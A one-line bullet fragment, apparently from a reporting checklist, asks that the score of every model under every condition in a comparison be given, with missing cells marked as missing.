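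- the score of every model under every condition in the comparison, with any missing cells marked as missing
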